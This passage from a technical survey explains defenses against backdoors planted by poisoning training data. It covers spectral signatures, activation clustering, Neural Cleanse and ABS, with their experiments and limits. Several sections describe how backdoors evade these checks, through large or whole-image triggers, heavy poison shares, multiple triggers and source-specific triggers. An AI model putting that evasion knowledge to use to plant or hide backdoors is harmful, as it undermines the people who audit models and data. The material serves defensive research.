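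The singular values, which measure how strongly the representations vary along each of the main directions, changed in the way the theory predicts:

| Images in the class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the second and third values with poison are close to the first and second values without it, so the poisoned images apparently added one dominant direction above the existing ones.

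These measurements allow a rough check of the lemma's condition. The poisoned planes shifted the average of the bird class by 6.2. Tran and colleagues mention that these two backdoors needed 500 images, and 500 images among 5,500 shift the average by one eleventh of the distance between the groups, so that distance was about 68. The widest spread of the clean birds was 1,194/√5,000, or about 17, which puts the groups about 4σ apart. The same calculation for cats and cars gives 5.6σ. Both figures are well short of the 8.1σ in the lemma. The method worked in practice without the lemma's guarantee, so the condition is sufficient but evidently not necessary.

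The next table shows selected results. The last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained only on clean data misclassifies as the target label.

| Target label | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
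| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

After removal and retraining, the attack success rate was usually within a percentage point of the clean network's rate, and at worst 1.5 points above it. Clean accuracy stayed between about 92% and 93%, as it was for a network trained without poison. A second architecture, VGG, gave similar results, although 250 poisoned images were often too few to plant a backdoor in it.

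The defense missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest. It missed 57 of the 250 when the attack succeeded on 74.2% of images, and none when the attack succeeded on 99.8%. This fits the explanation that the network creates the signature by learning the trigger. It also means that removing most of the poisoned images can be enough, because the few left may not recreate the backdoor.

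Reviewers for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, worried about naturally diverse classes. In a class called "mammals", for example, the top direction might separate bears, dogs and cats from each other instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. The published version includes a test that combines cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". When that class contained poisoned images of cars, the method removed every one in all eight trials.

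That result is encouraging, but cats and dogs are two equally large groups, so the pets test does not cover a class with a small, unusual and legitimate minority. One reviewer was also concerned about such benign outliers. They could look just like poison, and although removing them would not let a backdoor in, the retrained network might then do badly on those images. The problem goes beyond this method. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites a result that backdoors cannot be told apart from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

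### The defender has to guess how much poison there is

Spectral signatures require no clean data, but the defender has to supply the bound ε. If she sets it at 250, she removes 375 images from the class. An attacker who added 500 then has at least 125 left, which can be enough for a working backdoor. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (*SPECTRE*, 2021) used 125 images to plant a one-pixel backdoor with a 63% success rate on the same dataset.

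A high bound instead makes the user discard clean data. As written, the algorithm removes the same number of examples from every class, since the user doesn't know the target label. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, she would discard 7,500 images to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a widely available implementation. Its documented defaults are 33% for the expected share of poison and 1.5 for the multiplier, which together would remove about half of each class.

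Researchers who work on code models have found the bound particularly awkward. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) points out that the defender "must make a guess on the poisoning rate". It reports that for one attack, the defender would have to remove 60% of the training samples to catch 80% of the poisoned ones. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call prior knowledge of the rate impractical. They instead removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data, and varied the model that computes the representations and the number of singular vectors. The usual settings were suboptimal in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after a defense with the usual settings and 4.29% of the time after one with better settings.

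Le and colleagues could identify the better settings because they knew which examples were poisoned and could retrain and attack each model. A real defender can't do this. They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed is only weakly related to how well the attack works after retraining, so that share is a poor guide for choosing settings.

### Activation clustering: dividing each class in two

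Chen and colleagues had a slightly different idea of why poisoned examples stand out. A network classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign as "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign. It gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The two images should therefore produce different activations even though they get the same label.

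As with spectral signatures, the user trains a network on the untrusted data and then runs all the training examples through it. She records the activations of the last hidden layer and handles each class separately. Because distances become less informative in high-dimensional spaces, she first reduces each activation vector to 10 numbers. Chen and colleagues did this with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. They found it more effective than the more common principal component analysis, and got about the same results with six or fourteen components.

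The user then applies 2-means clustering, which places two centers among the points, assigns every point to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In the experiments, this put more than 99% of poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones.

However, 2-means always returns two clusters, even when a class contains no poison, so the user still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this and compared them on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

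**Reclassification after exclusion** tests a suspect cluster by training a new network without it and then having that network classify the cluster's examples. The user counts the examples that receive their given label, *l*, and those that receive the most common other label, *p*. She keeps the cluster if *l/p* is greater than 1. If the ratio is less than 1, she treats the cluster as poisoned and takes the most common other label as the source class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The drawback is that the user must train another network.

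**Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison split into 15% and 85%. A user who is confident that at most a certain share of a class is poisoned can reject any cluster smaller than that share. This test takes almost no computing time, but clean and poisoned classes sometimes gave similar results. Two clean classes split 30/70, while a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71.

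The **silhouette score**, a standard measure, is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one, so a high score suggests that the class really consists of two groups. The clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. At 0.15 the user would miss three of the ten poisoned classes, and at 0.10 would flag three clean ones.

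Chen and colleagues concluded that reclassification was the best of the three tests, and their claim to need no trusted data is strongest for that test. For the silhouette score, they wrote that the user would ideally have clean data to learn what score to expect. The size test relies on an assumption about the attacker instead of clean data, much like the bound ε in spectral signatures.

### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

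On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues put a small pattern in the corner of some images and labeled them as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, fewer than the 90% that calling every image clean would get right. The F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels.

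With 33% poison, raw pixels did much better and reached 90.8%. The network's representations therefore matter most when the poisoned group is small.

The second dataset was LISA, a collection of American traffic signs cut out of video from a moving car. Stop signs with an image of a Post-it note were labeled "speed limit". With 15% and 33% of that class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean examples without error. Chen and colleagues had no results for lower rates because they could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.

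They also tested a model that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labeled them negative. At 10% poison, the separation was again perfect. A person could then easily recognize the attack from a list of the main topics in each cluster, because the signature was at the top of the smaller cluster's list, alongside words such as "good" and "fun".

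The method also worked on diverse classes. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Clustering sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly into clean and poisoned, rather than separating the sevens from the nines or one source of poison from another. Their explanation is that a network doesn't need to learn differences within a class, but must still tell fours from sevens to remain accurate on clean images. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned images were indeed close to the legitimate images of their source classes.

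Once the user has found the poisoned examples, she can delete them and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried a quicker repair, in which she relabels the examples with their source class and continues training. On an MNIST network trained with 33% poison, this took 14 passes over the relabeled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. Error on a mix of clean and triggered images was 31% to 35% before the repair, depending on the class, and at most 1.6% after it.

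Clustering raised false alarms on a harder dataset, CIFAR-10. Tamang (2026) tested both defenses in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, where the clustering step flagged a cluster only if it made up at most 35% of its class. Tamang trained five networks on clean CIFAR-10 data, varying only their random starting point. The clustering step flagged no images for three of the networks, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images for the other two. Reclassification might have cleared those clusters, but Tamang did not use it.

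### Why weights alone are not enough

Both algorithms look for suspicious examples in the training data, so someone who has only a network's weights cannot use them. Their implementations in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, released by IBM, require the training examples and their labels as well as the classifier. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), notes that inspecting poisoned data "is only feasible under data collection". NIST lists both methods under training data sanitization, separately from methods that reconstruct a trigger or inspect a finished model.

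If a recipient ran a clean dataset through the suspect network and computed singular vectors or clusters, she would find no group of poisoned examples, because none of her examples contain the trigger. The customer of a training service has the same problem, because the service added its poisoned examples after receiving her dataset.

If the publisher of a public model also shares its training data, a downloader can check the data for poisoned examples. This helps if the publisher is honest and was the victim of a data poisoner, but a malicious publisher can leave the poisoned examples out. The downloader would then find no trace of an attack in the data, and the backdoor would still be in the weights. The downloader could train a new network on the published data, but would then no longer need the downloaded one.

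The data collector can delete the suspicious examples and retrain from random weights, whereas the user of fine-pruning has to repair a network that an attacker has shaped. If she has found enough of the poisoned examples, no backdoor forms in the new network. This defense requires at least one additional training run.

### Any size of trigger, but a distinct trace from a minority

Both algorithms compare representations and do not examine the trigger itself, so the trigger could in principle be a single pixel, a pair of glasses or a pattern across the whole image. The 2018 experiments do not show this, because they used only small triggers: a pixel, an X, an L, a corner pattern, a Post-it note and a signature at the end of a review.

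Hayase and colleagues tested both defenses on CIFAR-10 against a faint wave pattern that covers the entire image. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time without a defense, 97.6% after spectral signatures and 98.7% after clustering. (Their clustering defense was not quite the original. They told it which cluster to clean, and it then removed randomly chosen examples from that cluster.)

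Two other results are evidence against concluding from this failure that the defense requires a small trigger. First, the defense also failed against a single-pixel trigger when there were fewer poisoned images. Spectral signatures reduced that attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. With 125, the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% because the defense removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. Tran and colleagues had usually succeeded with 250 poisoned images, so the outcome also depends on the particular trigger and classes.

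Hayase and colleagues also found why the method failed. Clean images often vary more along some natural direction than the poisoned images differ from the clean ones, so the top singular vector aligns with the natural variation instead of the poison. Estimating the variation of the clean images and rescaling the representations to even it out made the poisoned group visible. Removing that group cut the success rate of the whole-image wave attack to 0.4%.

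Both defenses also need the poisoned examples to be a minority of their class. Chen and colleagues assume this when they treat the smaller cluster as suspect, and Tran and colleagues' lemma requires a share below one half. Tamang's test on CIFAR-10 shows what happens as the attacker approaches that limit. The poisoning rates below are shares of the whole dataset, but all the poisoned images go into one class, so their share of that class is much larger.

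| Poison in the dataset | Poison in the target class | Poisoned images found by clustering | Spectral score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time at the highest rate.

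Clustering failed there at least partly because Tamang did not treat a cluster as suspicious if it held more than 35% of its class. The two clusters may still have separated clean from poisoned images, but he did not check. He does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the geometry behind the lemma suggests a likely reason. The outlier score measures distance from the class average. When a class has equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both get similar scores. When 33% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned group is only twice as far from the average as the clean group, compared with ten times as far at 9%, which fits the gradual decline in the table.

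An attacker who knows about these defenses therefore has some room to choose how many examples to add, although half of a class is a lot of poison to hide from anyone who looks at the images. In 2018, both groups thought that evasion would be difficult. Tran and colleagues called the signatures "a certain barrier" to the design of backdoor attacks. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their defense, because an attacker would have to make poisoned examples resemble the target class inside a network whose architecture and training settings the attacker does not control, but they said the question needed further work. IBM Research was less confident when it announced *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, the release that introduced activation clustering. It named adaptive adversaries as a key next step, since attackers who know about a defense can often bypass it. Neither group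 tested an adaptive attack, and later attacks reduced the separation that both methods depend on.

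## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger from the model, May 2019

Someone who has only a finished model cannot use spectral signatures or activation clustering, and fine-pruning does not show whether the model ever had a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2019, is designed to determine whether a model has a backdoor, which label is the target, and roughly what the trigger looks like. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of every class, a method called trigger reverse-engineering. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the user treats that change as the trigger and uses it to repair the model.

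### A user who keeps the suspect model

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has received a model, has a set of correctly labeled examples, and can use her own or rented processors to test and modify the model. She does not have the attacker's poisoned examples, a point they stress in their conference slides. They also assume that most labels are uninfected, because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model is more likely to be caught.

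Wang and colleagues argue that discarding a backdoored model is often impractical. The user's task may be so unusual that no other service can train a model for it, or she may depend on one company's base model, which she adapts to her own purposes. If she never had the training data, she cannot start over. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, instead advise a similar user to discard the model and get another from a more trustworthy source. This advice increases the potential harm from a false alarm, because the user may discard a good model when repairing the harmless label would have reduced its accuracy only a little.

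Some of these experiments used a large clean dataset. Wang and colleagues ran the search on the full training set, which had 375,645 images for their larger face recognition model. For the repair, they usually used 10% of the training data, which was about 37,600 labeled faces for that model, but they used all 5,850 images of a smaller face dataset. Someone who downloaded a model might not have this much clean data.

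In an appendix, *Neural Cleanse* repeats the detection step with half of each test set and again tells every infected model from its clean counterpart. For the smaller face dataset, half the test set was 325 images, or about five per person. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with triggers that covered 6% of the image. It succeeded about 67% of the time with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% of the time with ten images, one per class. With so few images, the search can find a small change that moves all of them into a class that has no backdoor.

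### Why the target label should need the smallest change

Suppose someone wants a single fixed change that makes a traffic-sign model classify all 43 kinds of sign as "speed limit". If the model has no backdoor, the change has to outweigh the features of the 42 other kinds, so it will probably cover much of the image. If the model has a backdoor with "speed limit" as the target label, a small sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut from the other classes to the target label.

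Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to label *t*, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. If the trigger works on every image, it is itself a change of this kind, so the smallest one cannot be larger:

δ(t) ≤ |T|

This is true of a trigger of any size. But the defender doesn't know which label is the target, and can recognize it only if its δ is unusually low. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second relation:

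δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(i), taken over all labels i ≠ t

The part on the right is the small-trigger assumption. The trigger must be much smaller than the smallest change that would send all images to any uninfected label. The definition of a backdoor doesn't guarantee this, but Wang and colleagues argue that attackers have an incentive to keep triggers small because small triggers are harder to notice.

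That is plausible for a sticker on a road sign, but less convincing for an attacker who submits image files to an automated system, where perhaps nobody looks at them. Liu and colleagues also point out in *ABS* that nobody knows about the trigger until the attacker uses it, and by then it may not matter much whether people notice it.

The assumption is slightly stronger than the method needs. Only δ(t) has to be small, so a large trigger is still detectable if the model also responds to a small part of it or to some other compact pattern.

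### The search for a mask and a pattern

To search for a trigger by optimization, the defender needs a general formula for adding one to an image. Wang and colleagues use a pattern Δ, which contains a color for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which determines how much of the pattern shows:

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c)

Here *x* is the original image, *i* and *j* give the position of a pixel, and *c* is one of its color channels. The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1, leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0, and mixes with it at values in between. Zeros and ones are enough to represent a sticker, but fractional values let the computer adjust the mask gradually, as it adjusts weights in training.

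For a suspected target label *t*, the computer then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the images in the clean dataset. The model's output is f(x′), and the loss ℓ is low when the model gives label *t* a high probability. The second term penalizes large masks. It contains the L1 norm |m|, the sum of all the mask's values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is simply the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ determines how much a small mask matters compared with a high success rate. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the resulting trigger worked on more than 99% of the clean images. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

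This penalty also assumes that the trigger is small. The formula can represent a trigger that covers the whole image. If every value in the mask is α, the formula becomes αΔ + (1 − α)x, which is the blended trigger from the data-poisoning attack of 2017. But on a 32-by-32-pixel image with α = 0.2, that mask has an L1 norm of 0.2 × 1,024 = 204.8, almost 13 times that of a 4-by-4 sticker (16), even though a person might well notice the sticker first. The search may still find a smaller mask that activates the same backdoor, but if it does not, the target label will look much like any other.

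The user has to repeat the search for every label. For the larger face dataset, which has 1,283 people, this took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. For the largest models in the experiments, with 2,622 labels, a full analysis could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the labels settled after about ten optimization steps, so they stopped there and finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the time for the 1,283 labels to 1.3 hours, with nearly identical results.

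### Deciding whether the smallest mask is too small

The search returns a mask for every label, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and one of them has to be the smallest. The user therefore needs a test for whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. A few extreme values barely affect it. Each mask gets an anomaly index:

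anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The test flags a label as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

An invented model with ten labels has masks of sizes 15, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median size is 99. The distances from it are 84, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, which have a median of 5. The smallest mask therefore has an index of 84 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 11.3, and the user correctly concludes that its label is infected. None of the other small masks has an index near the threshold.

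Now suppose the attacker uses a larger trigger, and the smallest mask is 85 instead of 15. The median is still 99 and the MAD is still 5, but the index is only 14 / 7.413, or about 1.9. The test misses the backdoor, which may work as well as before. In this example the test flags only masks smaller than about 84.2.

Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Clean models can also produce such values, so this figure is not 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values are more than two standard deviations below the mean. If mask sizes followed that curve, a clean model with ten labels would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 labels would have a more than 60% chance.

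Real mask sizes need not follow a bell curve, but false alarms do occur in practice. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, a 2021 paper on backdoors that appear when someone compresses a model, reports that a threshold of 2 "sometimes leads to very high false positive rates". Xiang and colleagues also got false detections on clean models. They point out that the test compares the smallest mask with very few others, one for each uninfected label.

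The test cannot work with only two labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that the index is then always about 0.67. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Dividing the distance by the MAD gives 1, and dividing by the constant 1.4826 then gives about 0.67. Many practical classifiers, such as spam filters and medical tests for a single disease, have only two labels.

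The test is not much better with three labels. If the masks have sizes 10, 50 and 70, the median is 50, the MAD is 20, and the smallest mask has an anomaly index of 1.3, so the test would miss it even though it is one fifth the size of the next smallest.

Researchers still use this test to evaluate new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an attack on pretrained vision models and tests it in much the same way, ranking labels by mask size and a MAD score. It also adds a small penalty for masks whose neighboring values differ.

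### Six infected models

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four models with the BadNets method. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The models recognized handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and faces from two datasets, YouTube Face and PubFig. Two more face recognition models came from the paper on the Trojaning Attack, which computes triggers from the model itself. One trigger was a square and the other was a watermark of text and a symbol. Each covered 7% of the image.

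All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all had one below 2. In every infected model, the mask for the target label was smaller than the mask for any uninfected label. The table gives the size (L1 norm) of each trigger and of the mask the search found.

| Model | Labels | Attacker's trigger | Mask found | Uninfected labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
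| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

The 23 false alarms on YouTube Face are not surprising for a model with so many labels, since a normal distribution would predict about 29. But it would predict about as many for the clean version of the model, which had none, so it is not a reliable guide here. Wang and colleagues did not consider the false alarms a practical problem, because the flagged labels were easier to reach than the others and repairing them along with the infected label reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is a reasonable answer for a user who intends to repair the model, but it would not help a user who wanted to know which of the 24 flagged people the attacker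 was impersonating.

Every mask in the table is smaller than the attacker's trigger, as the inequality predicts. In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it, although some pixels were missing and others had the wrong color. The model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape, and the penalty removes pixels the backdoor does not need.

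In the two Trojan models, the search instead found a pattern in a different part of the image that looked nothing like the original trigger and was between a sixth and an eleventh of its size. All six reconstructed triggers, including these two, sent at least 97.5% of images to the target label. Wang and colleagues think the Trojaning Attack changes more of the network than necessary, so many different patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest. That would explain why a fairly large trigger remains detectable in these models.

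The difference also shows inside the networks. For each model, Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the real trigger, and the 1% that mattered most for the reconstructed one. They divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan models. A defender who uses the reconstructed trigger to find the backdoor's neurons will therefore find most of them in a BadNets model, but few in a Trojan model.

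The six models were a small sample and fairly shallow, with at most 16 layers. Qiu and colleagues tested four larger architectures, with between 19 and 152 layers, each on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. They used a simple patch that covered 3.5% of the image, well within the range for which Neural Cleanse was designed. The test flagged the infected model and cleared the clean one in only one of the eight cases, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two cases and neither in the other five.

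In deeper networks, the reconstructed patterns looked less like the trigger and more like features of the target class. The *ABS* experiments showed the same problem in a 19-layer network whose target label was "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, the search found either the real trigger, a yellow rectangle, or a pattern that resembled a wing. No attacker had tried to evade the defense in any of these tests. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model inspection methods they examined.

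### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

Wang and colleagues proposed three uses for a reconstructed trigger. One is a filter that protects the model while the user prepares a repair. The user finds the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, measures how strongly it activates them, and rejects any input that activates them above a threshold. If the filter is allowed to reject 5% of clean images, it misses fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets models. It misses 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models, because the real trigger activates mostly different neurons from the reconstructed one.

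Pruning removes those neurons permanently. Fine-pruning selects neurons that are idle on clean inputs, whereas Neural Cleanse deletes the neurons whose activation differs most between clean images and images carrying the reconstructed trigger. Unlike with fine-pruning, the defender can also test the result, so she keeps pruning until the reconstructed trigger stops working.

In the traffic-sign model, she had to delete close to 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer before the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, and clean accuracy dropped by about five points. The top 1% of neurons had been enough to activate the backdoor, but evidently many others could activate it too. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. In all four BadNets models, deleting at most 8% of the neurons cut the attack success rate to below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

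Pruning failed on the Trojan Square model in a way that could mislead the defender. After the defender pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3%. The defender can measure only the first figure, so she would think the repair had nearly succeeded.

Unlearning gave the best results. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of the training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the images, and kept the correct labels. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass over this sample so that it learned to ignore the trigger. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the attacker's real trigger, which a defender would not have, and with clean images alone. The table shows the real trigger's success rate in each case, in percent.

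| Model | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| GTSRB | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| YouTube Face | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| PubFig | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Trojan Square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger worked almost as well as unlearning with the real one. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. In the Trojan models, accuracy rose from about 71% to about 79%, but retraining on clean images alone raised it just as much, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training.

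In the four BadNets models, retraining on clean images alone hardly weakened the attack, which still succeeded more than 93% of the time. Unlearning used the same number of images and the same length of training, so the difference in results must come from the images that carried the trigger. This is better evidence than a comparison between papers, where several things usually change at once.

In *Fine-Pruning*, retraining on clean data also failed on traffic signs but completely removed a face backdoor, though with a different trigger and probably longer training. A shortage of clean data cannot fully explain why the face backdoors survived in *Neural Cleanse*, because the attack on the PubFig model still succeeded 93.3% of the time after Wang and colleagues retrained the model on all its training images. That retraining was short, however, with only one pass over 5,850 images.

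Retraining on clean images removed most or all of the backdoor from the Trojan models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojaning Attack depends on a few specially adjusted neurons, which ordinary retraining soon resets, while BadNets training spreads the backdoor through all layers. If they are right, the Trojaning Attack is easier to erase than BadNets, although it is harder to reconstruct and prune. Unlearning the reconstructed trigger is still the best choice for a recipient who doesn't know which attack was used, because it worked in all six models and took one to two orders of magnitude less computation than training from scratch.

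### Where the authors' own tests found limits

Wang and colleagues also varied the attack to see when the defense would fail. It still worked when they replaced the white square with a more complicated pattern, a square of randomly colored pixels. The anomaly index exceeded the threshold in all four BadNets models, and unlearning reduced the attack success rate to below 4.2%.

Larger triggers were a more serious problem. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in steps from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16. Once it was larger than 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, the mask for the target label was about as large as the masks for other labels, and the index fell below 2. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

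The limit differs between models because it depends on the masks for the uninfected labels. With more labels, a single change has to override more kinds of image, so those masks are larger and the test can detect a larger trigger. The user can estimate the limit for her own model by calculating the largest mask that the test would flag, as in the example with ten labels. The published percentages are not a reliable guide, since the *ABS* group found that Neural Cleanse detected no triggers larger than 6% of the image on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues noted that people can spot a large trigger more easily, but acknowledged that an attacker might find ways to make one inconspicuous.

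An attacker can also infect many labels, each with its own trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. It worked with up to 3 infected labels out of 10 on MNIST, 24 out of 65 on PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The median and the MAD describe typical labels only while most labels are uninfected. If four of the ten masks in the invented example had sizes between 15 and 18, the test would still flag all four. With a fifth mask of size 19, the median would fall to 59.5, the MAD would rise to 43, and the index of the smallest mask would be 0.7.

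The search still reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected label in these models. A cautious user could therefore inspect the reconstructed patterns herself, or skip the outlier test and have the model unlearn the reconstructed trigger for every label. With all 43 traffic-sign labels infected, unlearning them all reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%, which supports repairing a model without first proving that it has a backdoor.

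Several triggers can also share one target label. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model to respond to nine triggers, all white squares of the same size, placed in the corners, at the edges and in the center of the image. One round of detection and unlearning found and removed only one of them. After three rounds, all nine had success rates below 5%. Three rounds were too few to remove nine triggers one at a time, so unlearning a square in one position must have weakened the response to squares elsewhere. Nine triggers that looked very different from each other might take more rounds.

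The last test concerned triggers that work only on some source classes, for example a sticker that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for one change that works on all classes, which such a backdoor does not have. Wang and colleagues proposed searching separately for every pair of source and target labels. They tried this on MNIST with a backdoor for a single pair, and both detection and repair succeeded.

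The time this takes is a problem for models with many labels. YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million pairs of source and target labels, and at 14.6 seconds each the search would take about nine months on one processor. Wang and colleagues suggested a divide-and-conquer method that would need far fewer searches, but left its evaluation to future work. Xiang and colleagues found that without such a change, Neural Cleanse fails against a backdoor with a single source class. They also thought attackers had good reason to prefer few source classes, because using many means adding more poisoned images to the training set, which someone might notice.

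## Larger, changing and combined triggers, 2019–2026

Neural Cleanse looks for a small, fixed pattern that sends images of every class to one label, and it needs clean images for the search. By the end of 2019, four other groups had published trigger searches that dropped at least one of these conditions. Attack researchers soon used triggers that differ from image to image or that bend or recolor the whole picture.

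### ABS: testing one neuron at a time

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger without examining the model's inner layers. Liu and colleagues' method, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), examines individual neurons. It assumes that a backdoor that works on any image depends on at least one neuron that raises the target label's score whatever else the image contains.

The defender runs a clean image through the model and picks a neuron. She holds the other neurons in that layer at the values the image produced, varies the chosen neuron's activation, and records every label's score. In the paper's worked example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image, but the score for "car" rises sharply when she sets it to about 70. If the neuron raises the same label on all her images, it becomes a candidate. One image per label is enough, because a backdoor that works on every image should produce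 the same peak whichever image she starts with.

Neurons that detect ordinary features can also raise a label's score, so the defender searches for an image pattern that drives the candidate neuron to the suspicious value and leaves the rest of the layer nearly unchanged. The search usually fails for an ordinary neuron, because any pattern that activates it also activates others. If she finds a pattern and it sends most of her remaining images to the same label, she treats the model as backdoored.

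ABS doesn't compare mask sizes across labels, so the target label's mask need not be unusually small, although the defender still sets a maximum size for the pattern. Liu and colleagues also assume that each target label has only one trigger, that the trigger works on images of any class, and that a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. They explicitly exclude attacks that require a combination of triggers.

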